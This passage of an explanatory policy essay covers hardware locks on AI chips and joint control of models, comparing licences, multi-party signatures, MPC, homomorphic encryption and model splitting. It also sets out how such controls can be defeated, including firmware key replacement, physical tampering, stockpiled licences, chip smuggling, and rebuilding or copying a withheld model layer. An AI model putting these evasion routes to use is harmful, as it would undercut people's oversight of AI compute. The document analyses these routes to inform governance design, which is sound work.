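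A chip needs very little extra circuitry to check that permission. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a circuit by the researcher James Petrie that verifies a digital signature with about 40,000 transistors, a two-millionth of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. Petrie's design scatters 10,000 of these circuits across the chip, each able to switch off some essential piece of logic, and together they would use half of one per cent of the H100's transistors. Checking a threshold signature can take no more computation than checking an ordinary one, however many keyholders helped make it. A chip with a valid licence also runs at full speed until the licence lapses, whereas secure multiparty computation and homomorphic encryption slow down every step of a calculation.

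### How an operating licence works

A 2024 RAND report led by Gabriel Kulp divided the mechanism into a licence, a meter that records how much work the chip has done, and a throttle that stops or slows the chip when the licence runs out. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, Petrie (2024) worked out the simplest version he could, which a manufacturer might add to existing chips by updating their firmware (the built-in software that starts and runs a chip).

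Suppose the United States and China agree that certain chips may run only with the consent of both. Each chip's firmware contains the public keys for checking both governments' signatures, and each government keeps its own private key. Petrie suggested that each licence could require signatures from several regulators, or from a fraction of them such as two-thirds. He meant this to protect against the theft of one regulator's private key, but it would also give rivals joint control.

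The owner of a chip applies for a licence, a small file that names that specific chip, carries a serial number and permits a fixed amount of work. Petrie's example allows 10^15 clock cycles, the basic ticks at which a chip operates. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use them up in just under a week. If both governments approve, they both sign the file and return it to the owner. The chip never has to go online, since the owner can request licences by email and load them by hand.

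When the chip starts up, it looks for a licence that names that chip, has a higher serial number than any the chip has used, and carries the required signatures. These checks stop an owner from running a thousand chips on one licence, using the same licence twice or forging one. The chip permanently records the serial number, adds the licence's allowance to its meter and begins work. The meter counts down with every cycle, and at zero the chip halts until it finds another valid licence.

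The permanent record limits how often the governments can renew their consent. One way to make the record is to burn out tiny fuses on the chip, and Petrie guessed that a chip might have only tens or hundreds to spare. With 100 fuses, one per licence, a chip meant to last five years would need licences of about 18 days each. A government that withdrew its consent might have to wait up to 18 days for the chip to stop. Petrie's alternative needs no permanent record. The chip produces a random number, the owner sends it to the regulators, and the chip accepts only a permission that contains that number.

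Petrie chose to count clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and he only wanted to turn chips on or off. Kulp's list of things to meter also included arithmetic operations, energy, and data moving to memory or between chips. Several measurements would be harder to fake than one, and some could help distinguish kinds of work. For example, heavy traffic between chips is a sign of large-scale training.

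A licence for a set amount of work does not run out while the chip is idle, so an owner could save up licences to use after the governments stopped issuing them, unless the governments required proof that the old licences had been used before signing new ones. A licence with an expiry date avoids this problem but needs a clock that the owner cannot turn back.

A chip without a licence can be slowed rather than stopped. In the RAND scheme, according to Ansari, it drops to 1% of its normal performance. At that speed a 90-day training run would take almost 25 years, though the owner could still use the chip for small jobs. Chips that check licences are already sold commercially. Intel, for example, sells processors with features that customers must buy a licence to unlock.

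Petrie's minimal design has a weakness that matters much more between rivals than within one country. The regulators' public keys are part of the firmware, and the chip accepts any newer firmware that its manufacturer has signed. The manufacturer, or a government that can give it orders, could therefore issue firmware that changes the keys or removes the licensing. That is reasonable for American export controls, which Petrie had in mind, because the manufacturer is also American. But China would have to assume that the US government could have its key removed at any time.

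### Making the rules need everyone's signature

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would close that gap by requiring the keyholders' signatures on the firmware itself. Petrie and colleagues developed the idea for ARIA, a British government agency that funds research. They call the security processor in the sealed enclosure a guarantee processor. It can read all instructions and data going in or out of the AI chip and encrypt whatever leaves.

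If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate mechanism erases the secret keys inside, including the one the chip uses to sign statements about itself. It could also destroy the chip by blowing a large number of microscopic fuses. This mechanism has no connection to the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely. Otherwise, someone could use it as a hidden off-switch for the whole data centre. How well such an enclosure would withstand tampering by a state that owns the chips is much disputed.

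The guarantee processors of different chips can also exchange signed messages. If 20,000 chips train a model together, their processors can add up the computation and jointly certify that the training used less than an agreed amount, without revealing the total or anything about how the model works. Petrie and colleagues see this as a substitute for a trusted inspector. A human inspector thorough enough to satisfy one government would learn secrets that the other could not safely reveal, and the major powers would struggle to find anyone they all trusted.

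An owner could use the device just to prove such statements, whereas joint control would use it to enforce a set of rules. One rule might block training above a certain size unless the model passed a safety test. Another might require the chip to encrypt a model's weights before they left the enclosure, so that only other chips with the same protection could run them.

Aarne and Petrie set out a basic arrangement for changing the rules. The factory that assembles the device installs the public keys of the approvers, who would probably be major states or groups of states. Every approver must sign each update to the firmware and ruleset. An update expires after a set period, perhaps three months, and the device then locks unless the owner has installed a newer one. Some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, can extend the current update.

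If the approvers were the United States, China and a bloc of smaller countries, they might all sign a ruleset that ran from January to the end of March, and negotiate the next one during those months. If they agreed, all three would sign the new ruleset, and every owner would have to install it by the deadline. If China refused, the other two could not impose new rules, but they could extend the old ones for three months. This extension would prevent one approver from shutting down every chip by refusing to sign, although it would also change what each side could demand in a negotiation.

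The deadlines keep everyone on the same rules. Without them, a state could agree to a stricter ruleset, wait for its rival to install it and then leave its own chips on the old one. Aarne and Petrie would start with even shorter periods, perhaps a month, so that engineers could fix early mistakes quickly.

They considered letting a large majority of states change the rules but expected the major powers to refuse. The majority could write a rule that looked neutral but slowed down only a type of chip or model that one country relied on. Requiring every approver to sign prevents this but makes new rules slower to agree on. It also lets the approver least worried about a risk decide whether there will be a rule against it. Adding approvers makes this worse, because it raises the chance that one of them is not worried at all.

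The signing rule for an operating licence can differ from the rule for changing the ruleset. With three keyholders, if a chip needs all three signatures to run, any one of them can stop it. If it needs two signatures, two keyholders must refuse to stop it, and if it needs only one, all three must refuse. Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring only one signature for licences that apply to individual users, so that cutting anyone off would take a consensus of the major states. Rivals who each wanted the power to stop the others' chips would need to require all three signatures.

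### Buterin's weekly signatures

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, proposed a brake of that kind in January 2025. His essay defends d/acc, his philosophy of speeding up technologies that help people defend themselves without giving more power to a central authority. The criticism he found most compelling came from people in AI safety, who said that artificial general intelligence might be three years away and superintelligence another three, too soon for defensive technology alone to be enough.

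In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) considered what regulation he would accept if concerns about AI catastrophe were right, and he began with liability. People who used, offered or built an AI system would have to pay for the harm it did, and perhaps so would the owners of equipment it had hacked. He would turn to regulating hardware only if he became convinced that liability was too weak. One reason it might be too weak is that armies, which he thought were the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, are hard to sue and usually exempt from ordinary safety laws.

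In his scheme, large-scale AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that let it keep running only if it received a signature every week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of which would have no military ties. Consumer devices would be exempt. The aim would be to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment, to give people time to prepare. Until then, developers would hardly notice the weekly signatures.

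If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, and a cut in available computing power shrinks them proportionally, a 90% cut would set their size back by roughly 20 months and a 99% cut by about 40. AI capabilities would be set back less, because developers would still have the better methods they had discovered during those months.

Petrie's licence names a particular chip, but Buterin's weekly signatures would be the same for every device in the world, so anyone who had them could use them on any chip. To shut down one company or country, the three bodies would have to shut down everyone else too, including the data centres of the governments behind them. Two members could not cut off a third by signing only for their own chips, because the same signatures would work on the third member's chips.

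The three bodies could still announce a pause and then secretly give that week's signatures to a favoured army. To address this, Buterin suggested that the hardware could also require a zero-knowledge proof (one that reveals nothing beyond the fact it proves) that the signatures had been published on a blockchain, a public record that is hard to alter. Any signature that worked for the army would then be available to everyone.

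This is an advantage over per-chip licences if the keyholders are rivals. But it would also make the scheme useless for what Petrie's was designed to do, because a smuggled chip would keep working as long as all the others did. A pause that applied to everyone would still hurt some countries more than others. A country whose economy depended on AI would lose more than one that had barely adopted it, and a country with many older chips without the lock would lose less.

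Buterin also argued that having to go online every week would be such a nuisance that people would resist extending the scheme to home computers. He expected the scheme to stay useful longer than laws based on training cost. California's proposed AI safety law, SB-1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and shortly afterwards the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million. He also preferred limits that bound everyone equally to plans in which the United States would race ahead and then force China to accept limits. But he regarded the scheme as a stopgap, since whatever takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

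### A veto over all computing or only over new models

The signatures Buterin describes would give each of the three bodies a veto over all large-scale AI computing. Aarne and Petrie describe a similar arrangement in which each rival bloc could disable much of the others' AI hardware by withholding operating licences. They contrast this with a veto over training runs that go beyond existing models, or over much larger deployments of existing models.

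The broad veto is much easier to build. The chip only has to check a signature and count, whatever the owner is computing. The rivals don't have to agree on which work is dangerous, and an owner can't evade the veto by disguising its work. But a government that used the veto would interrupt everything running on the chips, including medical research and its own companies' services.

A veto over new frontier models would not affect ordinary uses. To enforce it, the chips would have to detect a frontier training run, and the simplest test is the amount of computation. An American executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The guarantee processors would have to keep a running total for each set of weights across chips and sessions. Otherwise, a developer could pause training at 60% of the limit and resume with the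 count reset to zero.

A fixed limit on computation also becomes looser as methods improve. If the computation needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a limit set now would in three years allow models that would take eight times that much computation today. The approvers could lower the limit only if they all agreed. A rule against new types of training would be even harder to implement, because its program would have to detect methods that nobody had invented when the approvers signed it.

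The two vetoes also protect a state that is behind from different threats. A veto on new training would stop its rival from building a better model. It would not stop the rival from running existing models on ten times as many chips, and those models might find better methods. Aarne and Petrie therefore include large new deployments in the narrower veto, though this broadens it.

Aarne and Petrie suggest a compromise that separates chips for research from chips for everyday use. Research chips would be subject to the veto. Everyday chips would follow a permanent basic ruleset that let people run approved models but blocked the development of new ones. A similar ruleset could guarantee that small clusters of chips always worked, whatever the approvers decided. Aarne and Petrie compare this guarantee to a bill of rights and expect it to be very difficult to build into early versions.

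The broad veto looks like the better choice for a first agreement between states that distrust each other, because enforcing it requires the chip to determine very little about the work it runs. The narrower veto would be much easier for states to tolerate, and they might move to it once they trusted the guarantee processors to distinguish between kinds of work.

### Why a lasting say could make a rival's progress tolerable

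The most ambitious claim for locked chips is that they could ease the commitment problem Fearon described. A state that is strong today but falling behind in AI would then have one less reason to fight while it still can.

According to Aarne and Petrie, a ruleset could give the weaker state a more lasting say in how AI is used. The stronger state could not remove the weaker one's key by becoming richer or better armed, because the chips would accept a new ruleset only if the weaker state signed it. They do not expect the weaker state to veto new rulesets often, but its power to do so would require the stronger state to keep offering it something in return for its signature, such as a slower pace or a share of the technology.

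Fearon's model shows how much the veto would have to bring the declining state. In the earlier example with made-up numbers, that state could expect 4.5 from fighting at once and only 1.45 from the best offer it could believe. If its veto reliably brought it more than 0.45 in every period, the total would exceed 4.5 and it would no longer gain by fighting. It would not need an equal share, which would be 0.5 per period. But it would have to believe that the veto would still work in the later periods, when its rival would be strongest.

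The chips could also help a leading state offer its rival access to a model as part of the deal. The leader might be reluctant to hand over the model's weights, because the rival could copy them or remove the safeguards. With flexHEG, it could install the model on the rival's protected chips, where the rival could use it privately but not extract it. The leader could also give up the power to take the model back. A state that could use its rival's best model, and had a say over the next one, would have less to fear from the rival's lead.

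Aarne and Petrie liken a mutual veto to a proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who expect states to deter one another from seeking dominance in AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. In both cases a state that feels threatened can stop its rival's project, but the veto lets it do so by withholding a signature instead of launching an attack that could start a war.

A state that makes its own chips could leave the arrangement by building new ones without the lock. Aarne and Petrie reply that this would take time, during which the other states could respond. States might also spread the stages of chip production among themselves so that none could make advanced chips alone. To be useful, the lock would have to last longer than it took the others to notice and react, though not forever.

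They also admit that a leading state would give up a great deal. It might prefer a narrower promise, such as never to develop anything that could disable another country's nuclear deterrent. A trailing state would have good reason to refuse, because nobody could list in advance all the inventions that might do this. By the time one appeared, the trailing state would have lost most of its bargaining power. On this argument, it should demand its key early, while the leader still has something to fear from it.

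### How close the technology is

Most of this hardware does not exist yet. Ansari's review, published in April 2026, rated 20 mechanisms for governing AI chips on a four-step scale from ready to deploy down to speculative. It rated multi-party cryptographic approval of training runs as speculative. Nobody had built a prototype or settled how to manage the keys, choose the signatories or proceed when one of them did not respond. Off-switches embedded in chips needed further research and development, as did reliable meters. Software that checks a chip's location needed only engineering work.

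Petrie had been much more hopeful in 2024. He estimated that a developer could produce a first version of firmware licensing in three months and a more robust one in six, and that the system could be on chips within a year. Nvidia's published documents suggested that the H100 already had the necessary security features. The two assessments differ mainly because they assume different opponents. Petrie accepted that someone with the right equipment could physically alter a chip to bypass his firmware, but hoped this would be too difficult to do to thousands of chips. Ansari also thought that developers could soon build a licensing system on existing commercial security features, but not one that would withstand a state with the chips in its possession, which is the opponent that rivals would face.

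Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop full on-chip mechanisms, and another four years to get them into enough of the world's chips. If the companies had started at the end of 2026, enough chips would have the mechanisms between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Buterin's critics gave him a timetable in which superintelligence would arrive around the start of 2031. If they are even roughly right, the first joint lock would have to be a firmware update to chips that data centres already own, with all the weaknesses that Petrie conceded.

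Governments have so far focused on locating chips. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have evaded these controls on a large scale. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that they brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026.

A location check uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. If the reply takes a hundredth of a second, the signal cannot have travelled more than 3,000 kilometres round trip, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. An owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip look further away, but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. IAPS, a policy research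 institute, judged in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that software could do this on chips in the near future at fairly low cost. Ansari reports an estimate of less than $1 million over several years for a network of several dozen servers.

In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require security mechanisms on advanced AI chips before export. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. The text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has diverted an exported chip. The department could choose periodic inspections instead of a mechanism inside the chip. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, objects that owners could prepare for inspections unless the inspections were random. In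 November 2026 Congress was still negotiating whether to include the measure in the annual defence bill, with a final text due in December.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had privately assured him the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine, so the only evidence is the recollection of one of the bill's supporters. His account is still plausible, because in December 2025 Nvidia announced a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data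 centres and could indicate which country the chips are in.

The Commerce Department tightened its controls again that November, releasing an interim rule to close a loophole affecting AI chips (Dille, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, 2026). Two weeks later, Nvidia expanded its own export control programmes, according to Dille's *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* (2026).

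Petrie and colleagues expected US export controls and demand for better model security to motivate much of the work on flexHEG's main components. Location checks for export controls require some of the same parts. A chip that can prove where it is must have a secret key that its owner cannot read, and a chip that stopped working when it failed to prove this would already have most of what an operating licence requires. Joint licensing also needs a second government's key that neither Washington nor the manufacturer can replace, and export controls give the United States no reason to add one.

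## The case for rivals jointly holding a model in shares

Rivals who cannot wait for special chips, or cannot agree on who should make them, could divide the model instead. Each government would keep one share of the weights in its own data centre, on ordinary chips, and neither could run the model without the other. A government that seized every machine on its own soil would still have only its own share. It would have to raid a data centre in the other country to get the rest.

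In *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting*, Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018), all at the AI company DeepMind, looked for a practical form of shared model governance, in which every training step and every answer needs all parties' consent. They were worried about theft and misuse because a model that takes months or years to train becomes very valuable.

A model held in shares is locked again after every answer. Simmons never achieved this for nuclear weapons once a president had released them. If the parties also train the model in shares, none of them ever has a complete set of weights to copy.

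However, this consent can be blind, because secure multiparty computation (MPC) can hide each party's questions from the other, leaving neither able to object to a particular question. Ma, Li and Schmid (2026) warn in *FuseFSS* that private access to powerful models may make abuse harder to monitor. Rivals who wanted a veto over particular uses would have to show each other their questions or agree on a test that the shared computation would apply to each question before answering it.

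### Multiplying numbers that nobody can see

Most of a neural network's computation consists of multiplying inputs by weights and adding the results. When the numbers are held in shares, the parties can add them without communicating, but they must communicate to multiply them. *SecureRouter* (2026) describes the usual multiplication method, which uses a set of random numbers prepared in advance, called a Beaver triple.

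Suppose Alice and Bob hold a weight of 3 and an input of 5 in shares, and neither knows either number. A dealer picks two random numbers, 2 and 4, multiplies them to get 8, and gives Alice and Bob shares of all three numbers. This sharing is simpler than Shamir's because the two shares add up to the secret, modulo 97.

| | Secret | Alice's share | Bob's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 3 | 40 | 60 |
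| Input | 5 | 70 | 32 |
| Random number for the weight | 2 | 50 | 49 |
| Random number for the input | 4 | 11 | 90 |
| Product of the random numbers | 8 | 25 | 80 |

Alice and Bob start by subtracting the 2 from the weight. Alice computes 40 − 50, which is 87 modulo 97, and Bob computes 60 − 49 = 11. They tell each other these results, which add up to 98 and leave 1. They subtract the 4 from the input in the same way and get 59 + 39 = 98, which again leaves 1. Now they both know that each secret is 1 more than its random number, so the product must be

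3 × 5 = (2 + 1) × (4 + 1) = 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15.

They can work out this sum without learning the 8, the 4 or the 2, because each of them adds up their own shares. Alice also adds the final 1, and gets 25 + 11 + 50 + 1 = 87. Bob gets 80 + 90 + 49 = 219, which leaves 25. Their results add up to 112, which leaves 15, but neither of them has seen the 3, the 5 or the 15. (If the differences had not both been 1, they would have multiplied their shares of the 4 and the 2 by the differences before adding.)

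Alice and Bob learn nothing about the hidden numbers from the differences they revealed. A difference of 1 would fit a weight of 60 just as well, if the random number had been 59. But they must use a different random number for each weight. If they subtracted the same 2 from a weight of 10, they would reveal an 8 and both know that this weight was 7 more than the other one.

The dealer is again a weak point. If the dealer told Alice about the 2, she could add it to the revealed 1 and learn the weight. Many of the fastest systems assume a dealer who colludes with neither party, and two rival governments might not find one. They could use further cryptography to generate the random numbers together, but that takes longer.

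### Why the messages take longer than the arithmetic

Llama-3-8B, an openly available language model from Meta, has 8 billion weights and uses nearly all of them for every token (a word or piece of a word) that it reads or writes. Martic and colleagues estimate that each multiplication in MPC requires more than 16 bytes of messages. At that rate, a single token would require 128 gigabytes. Newer protocols need much less because they hide a whole table of weights together and send it only once. They also combine all the multiplications in a layer into one exchange.

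The parties still have to wait for each other, because a model's layers run in order and the messages for one layer cannot go out until the previous layer is finished. In *Beyond Latency*, Huang, Maeng and Suh (2026) evaluated a common form of MPC on BERT-Base, a small language model with 110 million weights, as it read 128 tokens. This took 5.2 seconds when the two parties' machines were close together and 182 seconds over a connection with the same bandwidth but a round trip of 70 milliseconds. The researchers calculated the network delays from the number and size of the messages. The extra 177 seconds correspond to about 2,500 round trips.

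Washington and Beijing are about 11,000 kilometres apart, and a signal in glass fibre takes at least 110 milliseconds to go there and back. Those 2,500 round trips would take more than four and a half minutes, however fast the computers were. Processing many requests together helps a great deal, because they can share messages. Huang and colleagues found that processing 128 inputs at once raised BERT-Base's throughput 51-fold over the long connection. Joint control by MPC would therefore suit bulk work, such as analysing a large archive, better than conversation.

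The nonlinear functions that a model applies between multiplications take even more work, because they are not built from sums and products. One of the simplest replaces every negative number with zero, so Alice and Bob have to act on the sign of a number that neither can see. Alice's share of the result above was 87. If Bob's share is 25, the number is 15. If his share is 5, the total is 92, which stands for −5 when the upper half of the range represents negative numbers. Alice's share is 87 in both cases, so she can't tell the sign from it. To apply the function without revealing the sign, they have to convert their shares into shares of the number's binary digits and compare those, which takes several more exchanges.

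Language models also use softmax, which turns a list of scores into proportions. It requires exponentials, a division and usually a search for the largest score. *VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that in a training step where the main weights were public, multiplying tables of numbers accounted for only 9% of the data sent. Softmax and two other nonlinear functions accounted for nearly all the rest.

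Function secret sharing moves much of this work to an earlier stage, in which a dealer prepares keys that let each party evaluate a nonlinear function largely on its own. The technique cut the time for BERT-Base over the long connection from 182 seconds to 33. But each key works only once, and the keys for a single pass through BERT-Base take up about 14 gigabytes, even in the more compact system that Ma and colleagues built.

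### Running a model while it is encrypted

Homomorphic encryption avoids the long exchange of messages, because one machine can run the encrypted model on its own. The parties jointly create a public encryption key and a matching decryption key that exists only in shares, so they need each other only to decrypt the answer.

For AI, most researchers use the CKKS scheme, which lets a computer add and multiply long lists of encrypted numbers and shift their positions. After a limited number of multiplications in a row, the computer has to refresh the encrypted data, which is slow. It also has to approximate every nonlinear function with sums and products. For example, 1 + x + x²/2 is close to the exponential function when x is 0.1, giving 1.105 instead of 1.1052, but when x is 5 it gives 18.5 instead of 148.4. A wider range of inputs requires a longer formula, and language models produce a few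 numbers that are far larger than the rest. Researchers therefore adjust the model beforehand to keep its numbers within a narrow range.

These approximations need not make the model worse. In *Cachemir*, Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3-8B predicted text just as well with the approximate functions as with the original ones.

Nearly all recent systems for running models on encrypted data are designed to let a customer use a company's model without revealing the question, so they leave the weights unencrypted on the company's server. Rivals who jointly held a model would need to hide the weights from whoever ran the machine. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) states that its system does not protect the weights. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) notes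 that homomorphic encryption can hide the weights too, and that choosing whether to encrypt them affects only the speed.

The effect on speed could be large, because multiplying an encrypted number by an ordinary one takes much less computation than multiplying two encrypted numbers. If the rivals encrypt the weights but not the question, the first layer multiplies encrypted weights by ordinary inputs and produces encrypted results. Every later layer then has to multiply encrypted weights by encrypted numbers. The published times for homomorphic encryption are therefore best read as a minimum for joint control.

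MPC has a similar gap, though probably a smaller one. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) explains that when the weights are public, each server can multiply its share of the input by them without contacting the other. When the weights are secret, the servers have to communicate for each of those multiplications. But most of the time goes to the nonlinear functions, which take equally long whether the weights are secret or not.

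### Collusion and cheating

If two rivals hold a model under MPC, collusion between them is not a threat, because pooling their shares would amount to agreeing to unlock it. With homomorphic encryption, the model stays protected even if the machine's owner colludes with outsiders, as long as the owner cannot gather enough shares of the decryption key and nobody breaks the encryption.

Cheating is a more serious problem for rivals than collusion. Most of the fast systems assume semi-honest parties, who never break the protocol. In the multiplication above, Bob could add 1 to his final share, and both parties would then accept 16 as the answer. He could spoil the training or change a particular answer in the same way. *SecP-Tuning* (2025), a paper on training language models under MPC, acknowledges in a footnote that assuming dishonest parties is more realistic. It still assumes semi-honest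 ones because protection against cheating adds much more overhead and typically requires extra proofs that each party has followed the protocol.

Under homomorphic encryption, a dishonest host could send the keyholders a piece of the encrypted weights to decrypt, claiming it was an answer. As a fairly simple safeguard, each rival could run the same encrypted calculation on its own machines. The calculation is deterministic, so the encrypted results should match exactly, and the keyholders could refuse to decrypt any that did not. This would double the computing required, but neither side would need to trust the other's computers.

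### How slow it is in 2026

In 2018 Martic and colleagues wrote that homomorphic encryption increased the computation needed for each multiplication by a factor of more than 1,000, and MPC by a factor of more than 24. They ruled out both methods for training large networks. Researchers had by then applied these methods to small tasks such as recognising handwritten digits. Researchers can now use them to run language models with billions of weights.

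Progress with homomorphic encryption was especially fast in 2026. In September, Fan and colleagues had Llama-3-8B read a 128-token prompt in 366 seconds on an Nvidia H100. In November, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reduced the time to 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. The table compares these results with others, all of which assume semi-honest parties.

| Work | Task | Method | Cost | Can the operator read the main weights? |
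|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B reads 64 tokens | MPC, two parties | 10.6 seconds, plus 160 GB of single-use keys | Yes |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B reads 128 tokens | Homomorphic encryption, eight H100s | 25.3 seconds | Yes |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B reads 128 tokens | Homomorphic encryption, one H100 | 366 seconds | Yes |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B writes one token | Homomorphic encryption, one A100 | 97 seconds | Yes |
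| *SecP-Tuning* | RoBERTa-large, one step of full training | MPC, two parties | About 10 minutes and 970 GB of messages | No |

In ordinary use, writing one token takes roughly as long as reading all the model's weights from the chip's memory. Llama-3-8B's weights take up about 16 gigabytes, and an A100 reads about 2,000 gigabytes a second, so a token should take around 8 milliseconds. Yu and colleagues report 97 seconds per token, a total they put together from timings of the model's parts. That is about 12,000 times as long, and at that speed a 500-token answer, perhaps a page of text, would take more than 13 hours. By the same calculation, the MPC result of Ma and colleagues is about 1,000 times slower than ordinary use.

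Ma and colleagues also tested their system without a long-distance connection between the parties. They estimated that BERT-large, a smaller model, would take 23 seconds instead of 3 on a network with a round trip of only 4 milliseconds.

All of these models are small compared with those of the leading AI companies. In *SecMoE*, Jiang (2026) judged in January that systems for using models privately still handled only models up to a hundred times smaller than practical ones. A joint project might accept a very slow model for a few very important questions, such as whether a reactor design is safe. But it could not run a large workforce of AI agents this way, and most of the economic and military value that rivals are competing for would come from running models at scale.

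Faster hardware will help homomorphic encryption more than MPC, because computers improve faster than networks do and the speed of light limits how quickly a signal can cross an ocean. But Huang and colleagues projected that even if computing improved 100 times as much as communication, homomorphic encryption would still be slower than MPC, provided the parties had time to prepare the MPC keys in advance.

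Training a model in shares is even less practical than using one. RoBERTa-large has about 355 million weights, less than a twentieth as many as Llama-3-8B, but one training step took about 10 minutes with both the weights and the data in shares. Computing and applying the changes to the weights took 73% of that time. At 10 minutes per step, 100,000 steps would take almost two years and require 97 million gigabytes of messages.

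Rounding errors also do more damage in training than in use. MPC systems often round numbers in a way that very occasionally produces a wildly wrong result. When a model is only answering questions, this spoils one answer, but in training the error stays in the running averages that guide later steps. Xie and colleagues designed their protocol to detect and skip damaged steps without revealing to either party which ones it skipped. Their system came within 1.7 percentage points of the accuracy of ordinary training on all four tasks, and on one of them it was 26 times as fast as training the whole model under MPC.

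They achieved this speed by training only an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts a finished model to a new task. The finished model was public. This approach could suit rivals who wanted joint control of a sensitive capability added to a public model. It would not help them share a new frontier model, because they would need to lock its main weights.

### Splitting a model without encrypting it

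Martic and colleagues proposed model splitting as a method with much lower overhead. Suppose Alice has the first layer, unencrypted, and Bob has all the others. In each training step, Alice runs the data through her layer and sends the results to Bob. Bob runs them through his layers, compares the model's output with the correct answer, and works backwards to find how his weights should change. He then sends Alice the corrections that apply to her layer's output, and she uses them to adjust her weights.

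Each layer runs at normal speed, and each token requires only one message in each direction. If Alice and Bob split a model the size of Llama-3-8B between Washington and Beijing, Alice would send Bob 4,096 numbers per token. The round trip would limit them to about nine tokens a second, which is faster than most people read. An encrypted model would take more than a minute per token.

Bob can, however, replace Alice's layer with random numbers and train the model until it works again. How well splitting protects the model therefore depends on how much training this takes, which Martic and colleagues set out to measure. They gave the would-be defector all the training data and everything except the missing weights.

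They defined the hardness of completing a model as the expected amount of retraining needed, using the fastest method available, divided by the amount of original training. If the original training took 100,000 steps and Bob can restore the model in 40,000, the hardness is 0.4. It cannot exceed 1, since Bob can always train a new model from scratch.

Bob might also settle for a model that is almost as good, so they also measured the hardness of partial recovery. If an untrained model gets every picture wrong and the finished one gets 40% wrong, a model that has made 80% of that progress gets 52% wrong. Hardness at this level is the time retraining takes to reach 52% relative to the time the original training took to reach 52%, not relative to the full length of the original training.

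The researchers trained two image-recognition networks, AlexNet and ResNet50, on the ImageNet collection of photographs. They also trained two kinds of agent on dozens of Atari video games and a third on 28 levels of DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional game worlds. They then reset one layer or small block of layers to random values and retrained the model, repeating each experiment three to ten times.

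The experiments tested up to four ways for Bob to retrain: retrain the whole model, train only the missing part, replace the missing part with a larger one, or start it from a different kind of random values. Retraining the whole model was usually fastest.

Recovering full performance took about 40% of the original training compute for both image networks, and the researchers give roughly the same figure for many of their settings. Partial recovery often took much less compute, especially for ResNet50. Its design lets information skip past layers, so its abilities are probably spread more evenly through the network and losing one block does less damage.

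The size of the missing part hardly mattered. The researchers built two versions of AlexNet, one with about ten times as many weights as the other, and found no significant difference in how hard the missing part was to replace. The position of the missing layer mattered more. In one of the Atari agents, layers near the input were harder to replace than later ones, perhaps because every later layer depends on their output.

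The game-playing agents were harder to complete than the image networks. An agent learns from its own play, and one missing a layer plays badly, so at first it gets little useful experience to learn from. When the researchers let an Atari agent learn from a record of its earlier play, completing it became much easier. A partner in a joint project would probably have extensive records of how the system behaved, so the figures for agents without such records likely overstate how hard it would be for the partner to complete the model.

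The 40% is only an upper limit on the difficulty, because the definition refers to the fastest method that exists and the researchers could test only a few. They thought it likely that much faster ones existed. Finding one would lower the figure, and failing to find one would not prove the figure correct. The experiments date from 2018 and used networks that are tiny by current standards, so the same fraction may not hold for a large language model.

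The tests also concern Bob, who is missing only one layer. Alice is missing all the others, so she would have to pay nearly the full cost of training a new model. Rivals who wanted equal protection would each need about half of the layers, which would presumably make the model harder for either to complete. They should not give each party some of the weights from every layer, because Martic and colleagues expected a model split that way to be easy to complete. A common training technique already teaches networks to work with random parts missing.

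The messages may be a greater weakness than the missing layers. Bob sees the outputs of Alice's layer, and if he also knows the inputs, he can train a substitute to produce the same outputs. Martic and colleagues mention this danger but did not test it. Xie and colleagues later tested a similar attack on earlier systems for training adapters. On one task, the values one system revealed in a single step, for 32 examples, were enough to make a copy that agreed with the hidden adapter on 99.2% of new inputs. Copying a layer of a large model should take more examples, because a layer is much larger than an adapter. But Alice would reveal her layer's outputs for every example in a training run, possibly billions.

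Model splitting is therefore weak protection against a partner who intends to defect, though it might still delay one. If the original training took six months, 40% of that would be about ten weeks, during which the other side could notice that its partner had stopped cooperating and respond.

### Weights that keep changing

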